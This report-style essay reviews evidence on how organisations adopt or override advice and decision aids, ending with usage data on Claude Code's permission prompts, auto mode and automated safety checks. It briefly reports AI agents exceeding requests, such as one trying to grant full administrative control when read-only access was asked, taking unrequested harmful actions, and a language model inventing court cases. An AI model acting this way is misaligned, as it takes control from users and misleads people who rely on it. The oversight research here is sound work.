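Firms have a direct reason to use advice that makes them money. For *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to a group of Indian weaving firms nine years after an experiment with free management consulting. The original study, published in 2013, covered 17 firms with 28 plants. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems and recommending 38 standard practices, such as recording defects and tracking stock. They stayed four more months in randomly chosen firms to help carry out the recommendations.

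In the plants that received this extra help, the share of recommended practices in use rose by about 38 percentage points, compared with about 12 in those that received only the diagnosis. The extra help raised productivity by about 17% in the first year. Many of these practices were common elsewhere, so the firms had been missing out on profitable methods that others could have described to them.

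Nine years later, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted during the experiment, but they were still well ahead of the comparison plants. Two of the most common reasons were that managers had left and that directors lacked time. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few to other firms. Bloom and colleagues suggest that small improvements prompted by a diagnosis may not last as well as larger ones made with intensive help.

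An oracle's advice resembles the one-month diagnosis. The oracle could make that diagnosis much better, repeat it every day, and answer questions when a new manager arrives. But in the extra four months, people worked with staff in the factory. The ministry could hire people to work with staff on the oracle's recommendations, or let an AI agent do the parts that don't require being there in person.

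Advice that would benefit a firm may not benefit the employees who have to carry it out. Atkin and colleagues offered football makers in Pakistan a way to cut material with less waste. According to the summary by DellaVigna and colleagues, only 14% of the 132 firms in the study made more than 1,000 balls with it. Most firms paid their cutters by the ball, and the new method slowed the cutters down at first, so they had a reason to tell the owner that it didn't work. When the researchers offered workers a bonus for showing they could use the method, more firms adopted it.

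The owners could have tested the method themselves, but they relied on their cutters to judge it. A health minister likewise depends on hospital managers to tell her whether an oracle's plan is practical. If the managers object, they may be right, or they may only want to avoid the extra work, and she will often be unable to tell which.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs

In an experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya, Otis and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group a business adviser that used GPT-4 and answered questions on WhatsApp. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on how well their businesses did.

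This average combined gains and losses. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well beforehand improved their results by about 15% with the adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse. Both groups asked it for advice, but an exploratory analysis of the conversations suggested that the struggling entrepreneurs asked for help with harder problems.

GPT-4 is far behind current models, so a better adviser might have helped more businesses. But people who run a struggling business may be worse at explaining what is wrong, choosing among suggestions and carrying them out, and better answers would only partly solve this. Among governments, an oracle could most help already competent health ministries, even though weak ones have more to gain from good decisions.

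The experiment also gives a reason not to treat uptake as success. An owner who acts on advice that doesn't suit the business may do worse than one who ignores it, but if success is measured by uptake, only the first owner's result counts as good.

### Advice with a banker's approval

People may be more willing to follow AI advice if a human professional has approved it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues tested this in autumn 2021 at two branches of a large German savings bank (*My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, 2025). They trained a neural network to predict which personal loans would default. Then 27 bankers assessed loans, saw the network's risk estimates and made final recommendations.

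The researchers gave the resulting advice to customers who visited the branches. Each customer considered ten loans and decided whether to invest €100 in each, first alone and then with advice. At least a tenth of the participants, chosen by lottery, received the actual proceeds of one of their decisions. The researchers told one group that the advice came from an AI and another that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI. A third group also received the banker's AI-assisted advice but was told only that it came from a banker. The final sample had 130 customers.

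On four of the loans, the AI alone and the banker with the AI gave identical advice. Customers' final decisions matched this advice 79% of the time when they thought a banker had been involved and 68% when they thought it came only from an AI. These percentages are not comparable with the weight of advice in laboratory experiments, because a customer who already agreed with the advice counts as following it, and one who decided by coin toss would match it half the time.

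Across all ten loans, the banker's involvement raised agreement by an estimated 15.5 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for other differences. The effect was 21 points for riskier loans and 9 points for safer ones, though the smaller effect could be due to chance. Customers in the banker-and-AI group earned an estimated 45% more than those in the AI-only group. Following the advice increased earnings because most of it was good, and Yang and colleagues caution that the same trust could hurt customers if the AI were unreliable.

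The bankers had not made the advice detectably more accurate, since the recommendations were right for seven of the ten loans both with and without them. Customers also followed the advice about as much when they didn't know an AI had been involved, so they were probably not responding to a belief that bankers and AI make a good team. In a later online experiment with 100 people, Yang and colleagues gave both groups identical advice and told everyone it was right about 70% of the time. The results suggested that a human adviser makes people more comfortable following the advice.

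The chief medical officer's signature could have the same effect, making hospitals and the public more willing to follow an oracle's plan whether or not she had checked it. If she approved a bad plan without checking it, she would fail to stop it and would also make other people less likely to resist it.

### Official records

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, records whether agencies carry out its recommendations within four years. In the years up to 2024, agencies generally carried out 70% to 80% of them.

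Federal agencies adopted advice at three times the rate of the American cities, perhaps partly because they were under more pressure to act. The GAO checks on its recommendations for years, publishes a list of those still open and reports to Congress, which sets the agencies' budgets. Nobody put similar pressure on the cities to use their nudges. If this pressure explains much of the difference, a government that wanted to use an oracle well could publish the oracle's recommendations and require ministries to account for each one.

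The high rate also partly depends on what the GAO chooses to recommend. It shows agencies its draft reports and invites their comments, so its auditors learn which proposals an agency will resist. Advisers who want a high implementation rate have a reason to recommend that an agency issue a new guidance document rather than close a failing programme. Developers would create the same incentive if they rewarded an oracle for uptake, since it could get a perfect score by recommending what a ministry had already decided to do.

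Counting recommendations also treats easy and difficult ones as equal, regardless of how much each would help. An oracle might make ten recommendations, nine that would save 10 lives each and one that would save 500. A ministry that carried out only the nine smaller ones would have an implementation rate of 90%, but it would save 90 of a possible 590 lives, or about 15%. DellaVigna and colleagues' estimate that cities achieved a third of the possible gain is more informative than the adoption rate because it accounts for how much each nudge would help. Most official records contain no such estimate.

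Studies also define adoption so differently that it makes little sense to rank their results. DellaVigna and colleagues collected the following rates.

| What the organisations had tested or learned | What counted as adoption | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nudges in American cities | The department used the message after the trial | 27% |
| Development projects with grants from the US aid agency | The project reached more than a million people | 24% |
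| Policy experiments in Chinese regions | The government introduced the policy nationwide | 54% |
| A less wasteful way to make footballs in Pakistan | The firm made more than 1,000 balls with it | 14% |
| 38 management practices in Indian textile plants | Share of the practices in use nine years later | 46% |

The Chinese rate is the highest, but a high rate can result from poor evidence as well as from using evidence well. Wang and Yang, who studied those experiments, found that officials' choice of test sites and local politicians' extra efforts probably made the policies look better than they were. Some policies may have gone nationwide because of these inflated results.

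### Advice from the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) advises nearly every government on matters such as taxes, spending and interest rates. A country that borrows from the IMF may have to accept some of this advice as a condition of the loan, so its compliance partly reflects how badly it needs the money. Countries that are not borrowing are free to ignore the advice, so advice to them is a better comparison for advice from an oracle AI.

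In 2013, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined how far governments regarded the IMF as a trusted adviser. It found that officials in Asia, Latin America and large emerging economies were the most sceptical, while those in large rich countries were the most indifferent. The evaluation relied heavily on interviews and surveys, so it is better evidence of whether officials valued the advice than of how often they followed it.

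The evaluators saw a tension between the IMF's roles as adviser and global watchdog. A finance minister may not want to confide in an adviser that will publish a judgement of her policies. An oracle could face the same problem if a foreign company ran it, or if officials thought their questions might leak. Officials would then leave out sensitive facts, and the answers would get worse even if the oracle was honest and very capable.

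### A partly followed warning in the pandemic

On 21 September 2020, as COVID-19 infections rose, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies gave British ministers a list of measures to consider introducing immediately. The list included a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, advice to work from home, a ban on mixing with other households indoors, the closure of bars, restaurants and indoor gyms, and a move to online teaching at universities.

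The next day, the government asked people in England to work from home if they could and ordered pubs and restaurants to close at 10 p.m. It did not impose a circuit breaker. Infections kept rising, and England entered a second national lockdown on 5 November. Wales, which makes its own health policy, began a short lockdown on 23 October.

The government in London immediately adopted one of the five measures, or slightly more if early closing counts as partial closure. It chose measures that were relatively cheap and easy to introduce, which fits the pattern of selective uptake. But the scientists were mainly advising on how to reduce infections, while ministers also had to consider jobs, schools and whether people would obey. The decision therefore does not prove that ministers misunderstood or ignored the advice.

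A more capable oracle could have estimated the effects on jobs and schooling as well as on infections. It might have persuaded ministers that an early lockdown would be shorter, or that their compromise was right. Ministers would still have had to decide how much economic damage to accept for each life saved, and to defend that choice to voters who could not see what would have happened otherwise.

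### Whether quality predicts adoption

Across all 73 city trials, stronger evidence made little difference to adoption, but the difference was larger for messages that cities already sent. For those messages, cities adopted 90% of the nudges with a significant benefit (9 of 10) and 45% of the others (5 of 11). For new messages, the published totals imply that cities adopted 1 of 23 nudges with a significant benefit and 5 of 29 without one.

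These numbers are small, and the relationship with the size of the effect was weaker. But cities also picked the most effective version in five of the six trials where they had tested several nudges and adopted one. The quality of advice seems to influence which version an organisation chooses once it has a way to use the advice, but it has much less influence on whether the organisation starts doing something new.

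Good results may also have effects that a count of adopted messages doesn't include. In 22% of the trials, officials said the work had led the city to use similar nudges elsewhere or run its own experiments. One department stopped sending text reminders about hearings but began sending similarly worded texts about citations. Such influence was more common after trials with significant results. It resembles what Weiss called enlightenment, though the only evidence for it is officials' own reports.

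The city officials said they wanted senior decision-makers to make adoption a priority, and Shulman's proposed norm could put pressure on those decision-makers to do so. If voters blamed a mayor for abandoning a programme that a trusted oracle had recommended, the mayor would have a reason to assign staff to it. That pressure would probably get more of the oracle's advice adopted than more accurate estimates alone would.

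Some firms have dealt with inertia by letting software make the decision. They test two versions of a web page, and the software automatically switches all visitors to the one that performs better. DellaVigna and colleagues think only systems like this would remove the inertia entirely, since otherwise somebody still has to act on the result. A city could do the same with its letters. If officials agree with the advice but never get round to following it, they may see little reason not to let the system act.

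## Decision aids in daily use and what happens when people override them

American cities could let a successful letter lapse because nothing forced them to decide whether to keep using it, but judges, hiring managers and radiologists have to decide each case in front of them. In workplaces like these, software makes a recommendation in every case and a person decides. Researchers can count how often people override the software and, with more difficulty, estimate whether the overrides helped.

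Most of the software in these studies was simple and weak by today's standards, so the results are better evidence of how people treat recommendations than of how well people and current AI work together.

### Hiring managers and a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for routine service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. An online test rated applicants green (most promising), yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. Workers in these jobs often left within a few months, after weeks of paid training, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Once the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer.

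The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired one applicant over a better-rated one from the same pool, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible in that pool. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow applicant was hired over two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, the maximum, so the exception rate is 2/6, or 33%. The average rate was 22%.

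Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about ten percentage points), new workers stayed 6% to 7% less time. Hoffman and colleagues had output figures for about a quarter of the workers and found no sign that these managers were choosing people who would leave early but work faster.

The firms did not record job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where a green applicant turned the job down. The researchers therefore looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. These greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, but only 4% longer than the yellows, a difference that could be due to chance.

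### Judges and risk scores

In a large mid-Atlantic US city, software estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. Judges usually decide from a short report they read before the hearing, which tends to last less than five minutes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 of these cases, which 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

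It is hard to tell whether these overrides helped, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have missed court if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released almost everyone, so the researchers could use the differences between judges to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved. They also compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look less accurate.

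By this measure, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by picking their overrides at random.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a risk score that Virginia courts began using in the early 2000s to recommend which nonviolent offenders to keep out of prison or jail. Judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations. The score still influenced them, since offenders just below the cutoff were six percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above it. But the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

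One reason was that judges were lenient with young offenders, who had high scores largely because of their age. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. In a later version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulated judges following every recommendation. In the simulation, fewer people went to prison, but young people received longer sentences.

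### Recommendations as political cover

Recommendations seem to influence judges partly by changing their risk of blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks recommendations may reduce the blame judges risk for some decisions.

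Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for those at high risk. The score gave no grounds for shorter sentences, yet average sentences fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges politically if an offender they had treated leniently committed another crime.

These results support Shulman's idea that officials will follow advice more readily if they can cite it in their defence. He also hoped that public pressure would make officials follow good advice, but the evidence for that is less encouraging. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain defendants. The judges returned to their usual behaviour shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.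 Voters can see the crimes of a defendant whom a judge released, but not that a detained defendant would have turned up for trial. A health minister under similar pressure might follow an oracle's advice to close schools but not its advice to reopen them.

### Retailers

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha describe an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could override a tool's data-based recommendations. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They lowered it for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. Past sales are probably a poorer guide to demand for growing products, so a merchant's knowledge would be more useful there.

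The fashion retailer Zalando, where algorithms set most prices, tried limiting managers' overrides instead of abolishing them. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, a summary of research by Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, describes two experiments there that covered more than 700,000 products. In one, the company forecast which overrides would do badly and blocked those, and profits rose significantly.

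### Radiologists and other clinicians

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimates of how likely various diseases were. The AI was a 2019 design, far behind current systems, but it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged by agreement with a panel of five experienced specialists.

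Seeing the AI's estimates reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but it did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. They became more accurate when the AI gave a disease a very low probability and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight, and they treated them as independent evidence even though they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. If a faint shadow makes a radiologist suspect pneumonia, and the AI suspects it because of the same shadow, the AI's estimate adds little, but she becomes more confident, as if a separate test had come back positive. An epidemiologist at the ministry could make the same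 mistake if she and the oracle had relied on the same faulty hospital returns.

A person who combined both sources perfectly would have been slightly more accurate than the AI alone, scoring 0.88 against the AI's 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given how radiologists actually performed, the best arrangement assigned most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

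Language models can read a clinical history and answer questions about their reasoning, so they might work better with doctors than earlier decision aids did. In an early trial in 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. But those who could consult GPT-4 did no better, within the margin of error, than those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians working without it.

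A much larger study from 2025 was more encouraging. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, compared clinicians with and without an AI assistant across 39,849 patient visits. The assistant checked clinicians' notes as they worked and alerted them to possible mistakes, and the clinicians decided what to do. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant.

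Unlike the radiology evidence, the Nairobi study shows that AI advice can reduce mistakes in routine care when people keep the final decision. One possible reason is that the clinicians formed their own view first and saw the AI's view mainly when it differed from theirs. But no patients received care from the AI alone, so the study cannot show whether the clinicians improved or worsened the AI's decisions.

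### Why better AI makes overrides look worse

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone made that comparison in 2024 by pooling 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so few of them involved modern chatbots.

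They also found that combining people and AI helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. If this pattern continues, the measured benefit of removing the person will grow as AI improves.

Simple algebra shows why. In a yes-or-no decision, overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision, and overriding a right one always gives the wrong decision. Let p be the share of recommendations that are right, c the share of wrong recommendations that a person overrides, and f the share of right ones they override. The overrides change accuracy by (1 − p)c − pf, so they help only if c/f is greater than p/(1 − p).

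Suppose an official overrides half of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, so that c/f is 10.

| Share of recommendations that are right | How large c/f must be for overrides to help | Effect of this official's overrides on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | more than 4 | +6.0 points |
| 95% | more than 19 | −2.3 points |
| 99% | more than 99 | −4.5 points |

The official is equally skilled in every row. Her overrides become harmful only because the AI has improved and she now has fewer mistakes to catch. She could avoid this by overriding less often as the AI gets better, but she would have to notice the improvement.

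In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won an online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and programs, defeating teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were weaker players but better at deciding when to rely on each program. According to Gwern, within a few years teams increasingly lost because of their human members.

Chess is an unusually favourable case for removing the person from the decision. The program has complete information about the position, both players want only to win, and the worst result of any mistake is a lost game. Government decisions usually lack all of these features.

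### Information, other aims and good overriders

The bail judges who did better than the algorithm seem to have had information that the algorithm lacked. They overrode it about as often as the other judges, and in cases that looked similar on paper. But when Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges about how they set bail, the better ones said they put much more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial.

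A city that wanted to let only the best judges override the algorithm would have trouble identifying them. The judges who did better than the algorithm had about as many years of experience as the others, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the researchers considered most estimates for individual judges too imprecise. They could estimate what share of judges did better than the algorithm, but they couldn't say with confidence which judges those were. A health ministry makes far fewer comparable decisions, so it would have even more trouble finding out which officials to trust with a veto.

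Having extra information also doesn't always justify having the final say, because people can often give that information to the AI. If a judge knows that a defendant has just started treatment for addiction, the court could add this to the algorithm's data. The ministry's officials could tell the oracle that a hospital's generator is broken and ask again. Agarwal and colleagues note that privacy law and practical difficulties made clinical histories hard to obtain for training their AI. A person still has an advantage where these obstacles remain, or where patients will tell something only to a doctor. That advantage will shrink as institutions connect AI to more of their records.

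People may also override software to pursue an aim that it does not measure. Virginia's judges spared young offenders with high scores, which would have been wrong if reoffending were all that mattered. Stevenson and Doleac think earlier studies may have treated this sort of mercy as a mistake and so exaggerated how badly judges predict crime. But the freedom to override software for legitimate reasons also allows people to discriminate. Virginia's judges were more lenient with white offenders who had high scores than with black offenders who had the same scores.

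The bail judges can't use this defence, because the law required them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar for defendants of different races, ages and levels of education. Whether the defence holds therefore depends on whether the people in charge have really agreed on a single aim. A car-parts retailer mostly has, but a ministry that has to weigh deaths against schooling and jobs has not. A study that counted only deaths would record some of the ministry's reasonable overrides as errors.

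### Rare errors

The bail study provides no evidence that people prevent the worst decisions, which could justify keeping them involved even if they make ordinary decisions slightly worse. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only new violent crimes and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

But a bail algorithm deals with one defendant at a time, which limits the damage from any one mistake. Software that acts at scale can do far more damage. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) mentions algorithms that tracked competitors' prices until a textbook cost $23 million. In another case, thousands of products went on sale for £0.01 each, and some small sellers lost up to £100,000. Almost anyone who looked at these prices would have stopped them.

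A person can lower accuracy and still be worth having, as an invented example shows. Suppose the oracle gives the ministry 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right, 49 are ordinary mistakes that would each kill one person, and one is a disaster that would kill 500. Assume that overriding a right recommendation causes one death and that overriding a wrong one prevents all the harm. One official overrides 200 recommendations, of which 180 are right, 19 are ordinary mistakes and one is the disaster. A more selective official overrides only ten, nine right ones and the disaster.

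| Arrangement | Right decisions | Ordinary mistakes | Disasters | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews the recommendations | 950 | 49 | 1 | 549 |
| An official overrides 200 | 790 | 210 | 0 | 210 |
| An official overrides 10 | 942 | 58 | 0 | 58 |

The first official reduces accuracy from 95% to 79%. Someone who measured only accuracy would recommend removing her, but she saves 339 lives. The second official does far better because she leaves ordinary decisions alone and looks only for signs of disaster. Zalando's experiment suggests that an institution could move from the first arrangement towards the second by blocking the overrides most likely to be bad, as long as it doesn't block the vital one.

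The example also assumes that the official recognises the disaster. Her other overrides cause 161 more deaths than they prevent, so having her saves lives on balance only if her chance of stopping the disaster is above 161/500, about 32%. If she overrode 20% of the recommendations at random, her chance would be 20%.

Researchers could easily miss her value. If one recommendation in 1,000 is a disaster on average, a study of 1,000 decisions has a 37% chance of containing none. It would then record all the harm her overrides did without their main benefit. When the possible damage is very large, this is a reason to doubt that full automation is justified just because overrides do harm on average, but it isn't evidence that people actually catch the disasters.

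The evidence on whether people catch a decision aid's mistakes is mixed. In 2020, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. But *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* mentions lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. The hotline staff had other information about each family that could make a wrong score look odd, while the lawyers would have had to look up the cases to find the error, and didn't.

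The harm in an oracle's worst recommendations could be obvious or hard to detect. Officials may well reject a plan to turn off the ventilators in a children's hospital. They are much less likely to reject a vaccine recipe with a subtle flaw, because almost none of them could spot it.

### The reasons people give

*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) reports interviews with 16 American experts in medicine, law, journalism and public services. Some were practitioners and others were researchers who worked closely with them. They mostly discussed whether to consult AI at all, but many of their reasons would also apply to overriding it.

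Several interviewees thought experience gave people a sense of context that the software lacked. An expert on public services said human mistakes were easier to explain, for example when somebody had skipped a check. A legal expert pointed out that a defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert witness but not a risk score. Interviewees were more positive about chatbots, which can at least answer follow-up questions, as an oracle could.

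The clinicians were also more comfortable when mistakes were easy to spot. One health worker was happy to ask AI for spreadsheet formulas because a wrong formula would not work. It is harder to tell when a recommendation about a patient is wrong, and the clinicians were warier of those. Extra work was another obstacle, especially for people already close to burning out.

These reasons are plausible, but people are unreliable at explaining their own bad overrides. A judge who detains a harmless defendant because of somebody else's crime probably believes she is using her experience. Sixteen interviews, only two of them with legal experts, are also too few to show how common each reason is.

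Liability came up repeatedly. One medical researcher said that if he were a doctor paying for expensive malpractice insurance, he would not want instructions from an algorithm unless somebody else took on the liability. Liability gives professionals a reason to insist on making the final decision, whether or not their overrides help patients. A company might persuade them to give up that decision by taking on the liability itself. Some AI vendors already offer to compensate law firms for a chatbot's errors, although the lawyer remains responsible to the client.

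## Usage data and surveys on how much people let AI do

Doctors and lawyers often keep the final decision because they are liable for it. Programmers who use AI agents are usually freer to choose how much the agent does without asking, and AI companies have begun to publish records of what these programmers choose.

The best-documented product is Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings, so its records show what people did when they could choose to stop approving each one.

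### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people don't necessarily give up oversight as they gain experience, but move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

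But most interruptions seem to have little to do with preventing harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users who stop an agent for misreading a request are monitoring its work, but not necessarily for danger. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

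The figures don't prove that experience itself makes people delegate. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

Anthropic also examined use of its API, the service through which other companies build Claude into their products. It estimated that people were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. In this data, people are least involved in the work that is hardest to check, partly because long tasks have too many steps to approve one by one.

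On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. These questions are useful, but they also let the agent partly determine what a person looks at. If the health ministry's agent asked for help only when it was unsure, it would not alert officials to mistakes it made confidently.

### Whether people hold back more than they need to

Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its main evidence is that the longest turns have become longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, which suggests that the existing models could already have worked for longer. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the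 hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

The study also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic acknowledges that these figures are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, and a model might finish the same task in minutes.

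METR's estimate is also for a success rate of 50%. Part of the overhang may therefore be sensible caution, since someone who would lose a lot from a failure has good reason to give a model less autonomy than it can handle half the time.

If the overhang is real, an AI doesn't get more authority as soon as it becomes capable of using it, which helps people who want to keep it as an adviser. But people could hand over a lot of authority quickly, without any improvement in the AI, if their habits or the product's settings changed.

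### A new default

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users who had already set a different default could keep it, and large organisations still had to opt in.

In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated check examines each action and is designed to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and to let the rest go ahead. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. In one case inside the company, the check stopped the agent when it tried to grant full administrative control after someone asked for read-only access to billing records.

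Many users had stopped approving each step long before this. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point switched off the permission prompts or told the software not to ask again about certain kinds of commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. The new default therefore replaced some human review but also added a check to sessions that would otherwise have had none.

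Users approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw. They may still have read them carefully, since most of the requested actions were probably safe. But the company says developers may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, and spending 30 seconds on each of 100 prompts would take 50 minutes.

At business customers that adopted auto mode, developers who used it shipped about 25% more code changes, which is consistent with the theoretical case for removing review. But the comparison wasn't randomised, so the most productive developers may have switched first. The number of changes also doesn't measure how useful they were.

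In October, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, although the data it had published came only from Claude Code. Users could still choose manual approval, but a supplier can change how much authority an AI has through a setting that few customers think about. A ministry that wanted its AI to remain an adviser would have to check the settings after every update.

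### Who stopped the dangerous commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to find out whether people notice danger. The testers did coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

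The published totals imply the following results.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the human testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands that the check missed.

They also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Gwern expected people to check a trusted tool less over time. Here the decline happened within a single session, though boredom may explain it better than trust.

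The company that ran this test sells the product, and auto mode lets customers use more of it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers whose own files were at risk, but knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful.

The result also leaves out false alarms, which matter because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked something in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto, but doesn't report how many of those blocks were mistakes.

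Weaker evidence from people's own work supports the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so other differences between the groups could explain the gap.

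The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This could work better than having them approve every action, because someone who reviews two important changes a day can give each more attention than someone who clicks through 200 prompts.

### Steps and plans

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval before starting work, but only 3% of permission prompts.

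A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and users usually have opinions about how their project should go. A permission prompt interrupts them with a single command whose effects they have to work out. People therefore probably approve many individual steps without checking them, whereas they do review plans.

Rejecting a plan is also an easy way to ask for changes, so the 39% must include many users who were just refining their request. Anthropic did not test whether people would notice a dangerous plan, and people might miss one that suited their aims and sounded reasonable.

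*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers about why they intervened while an agent was working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Fewer (34%) said they intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers seem to check mainly whether an agent is doing what they want.

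Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without much scrutiny. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code can miss a harmful action, such as copying a password file, that leaves no trace in the finished code.

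Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of any. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues accounted for how much people used agents. The EU's requirement that overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on AI may therefore achieve little by itself.

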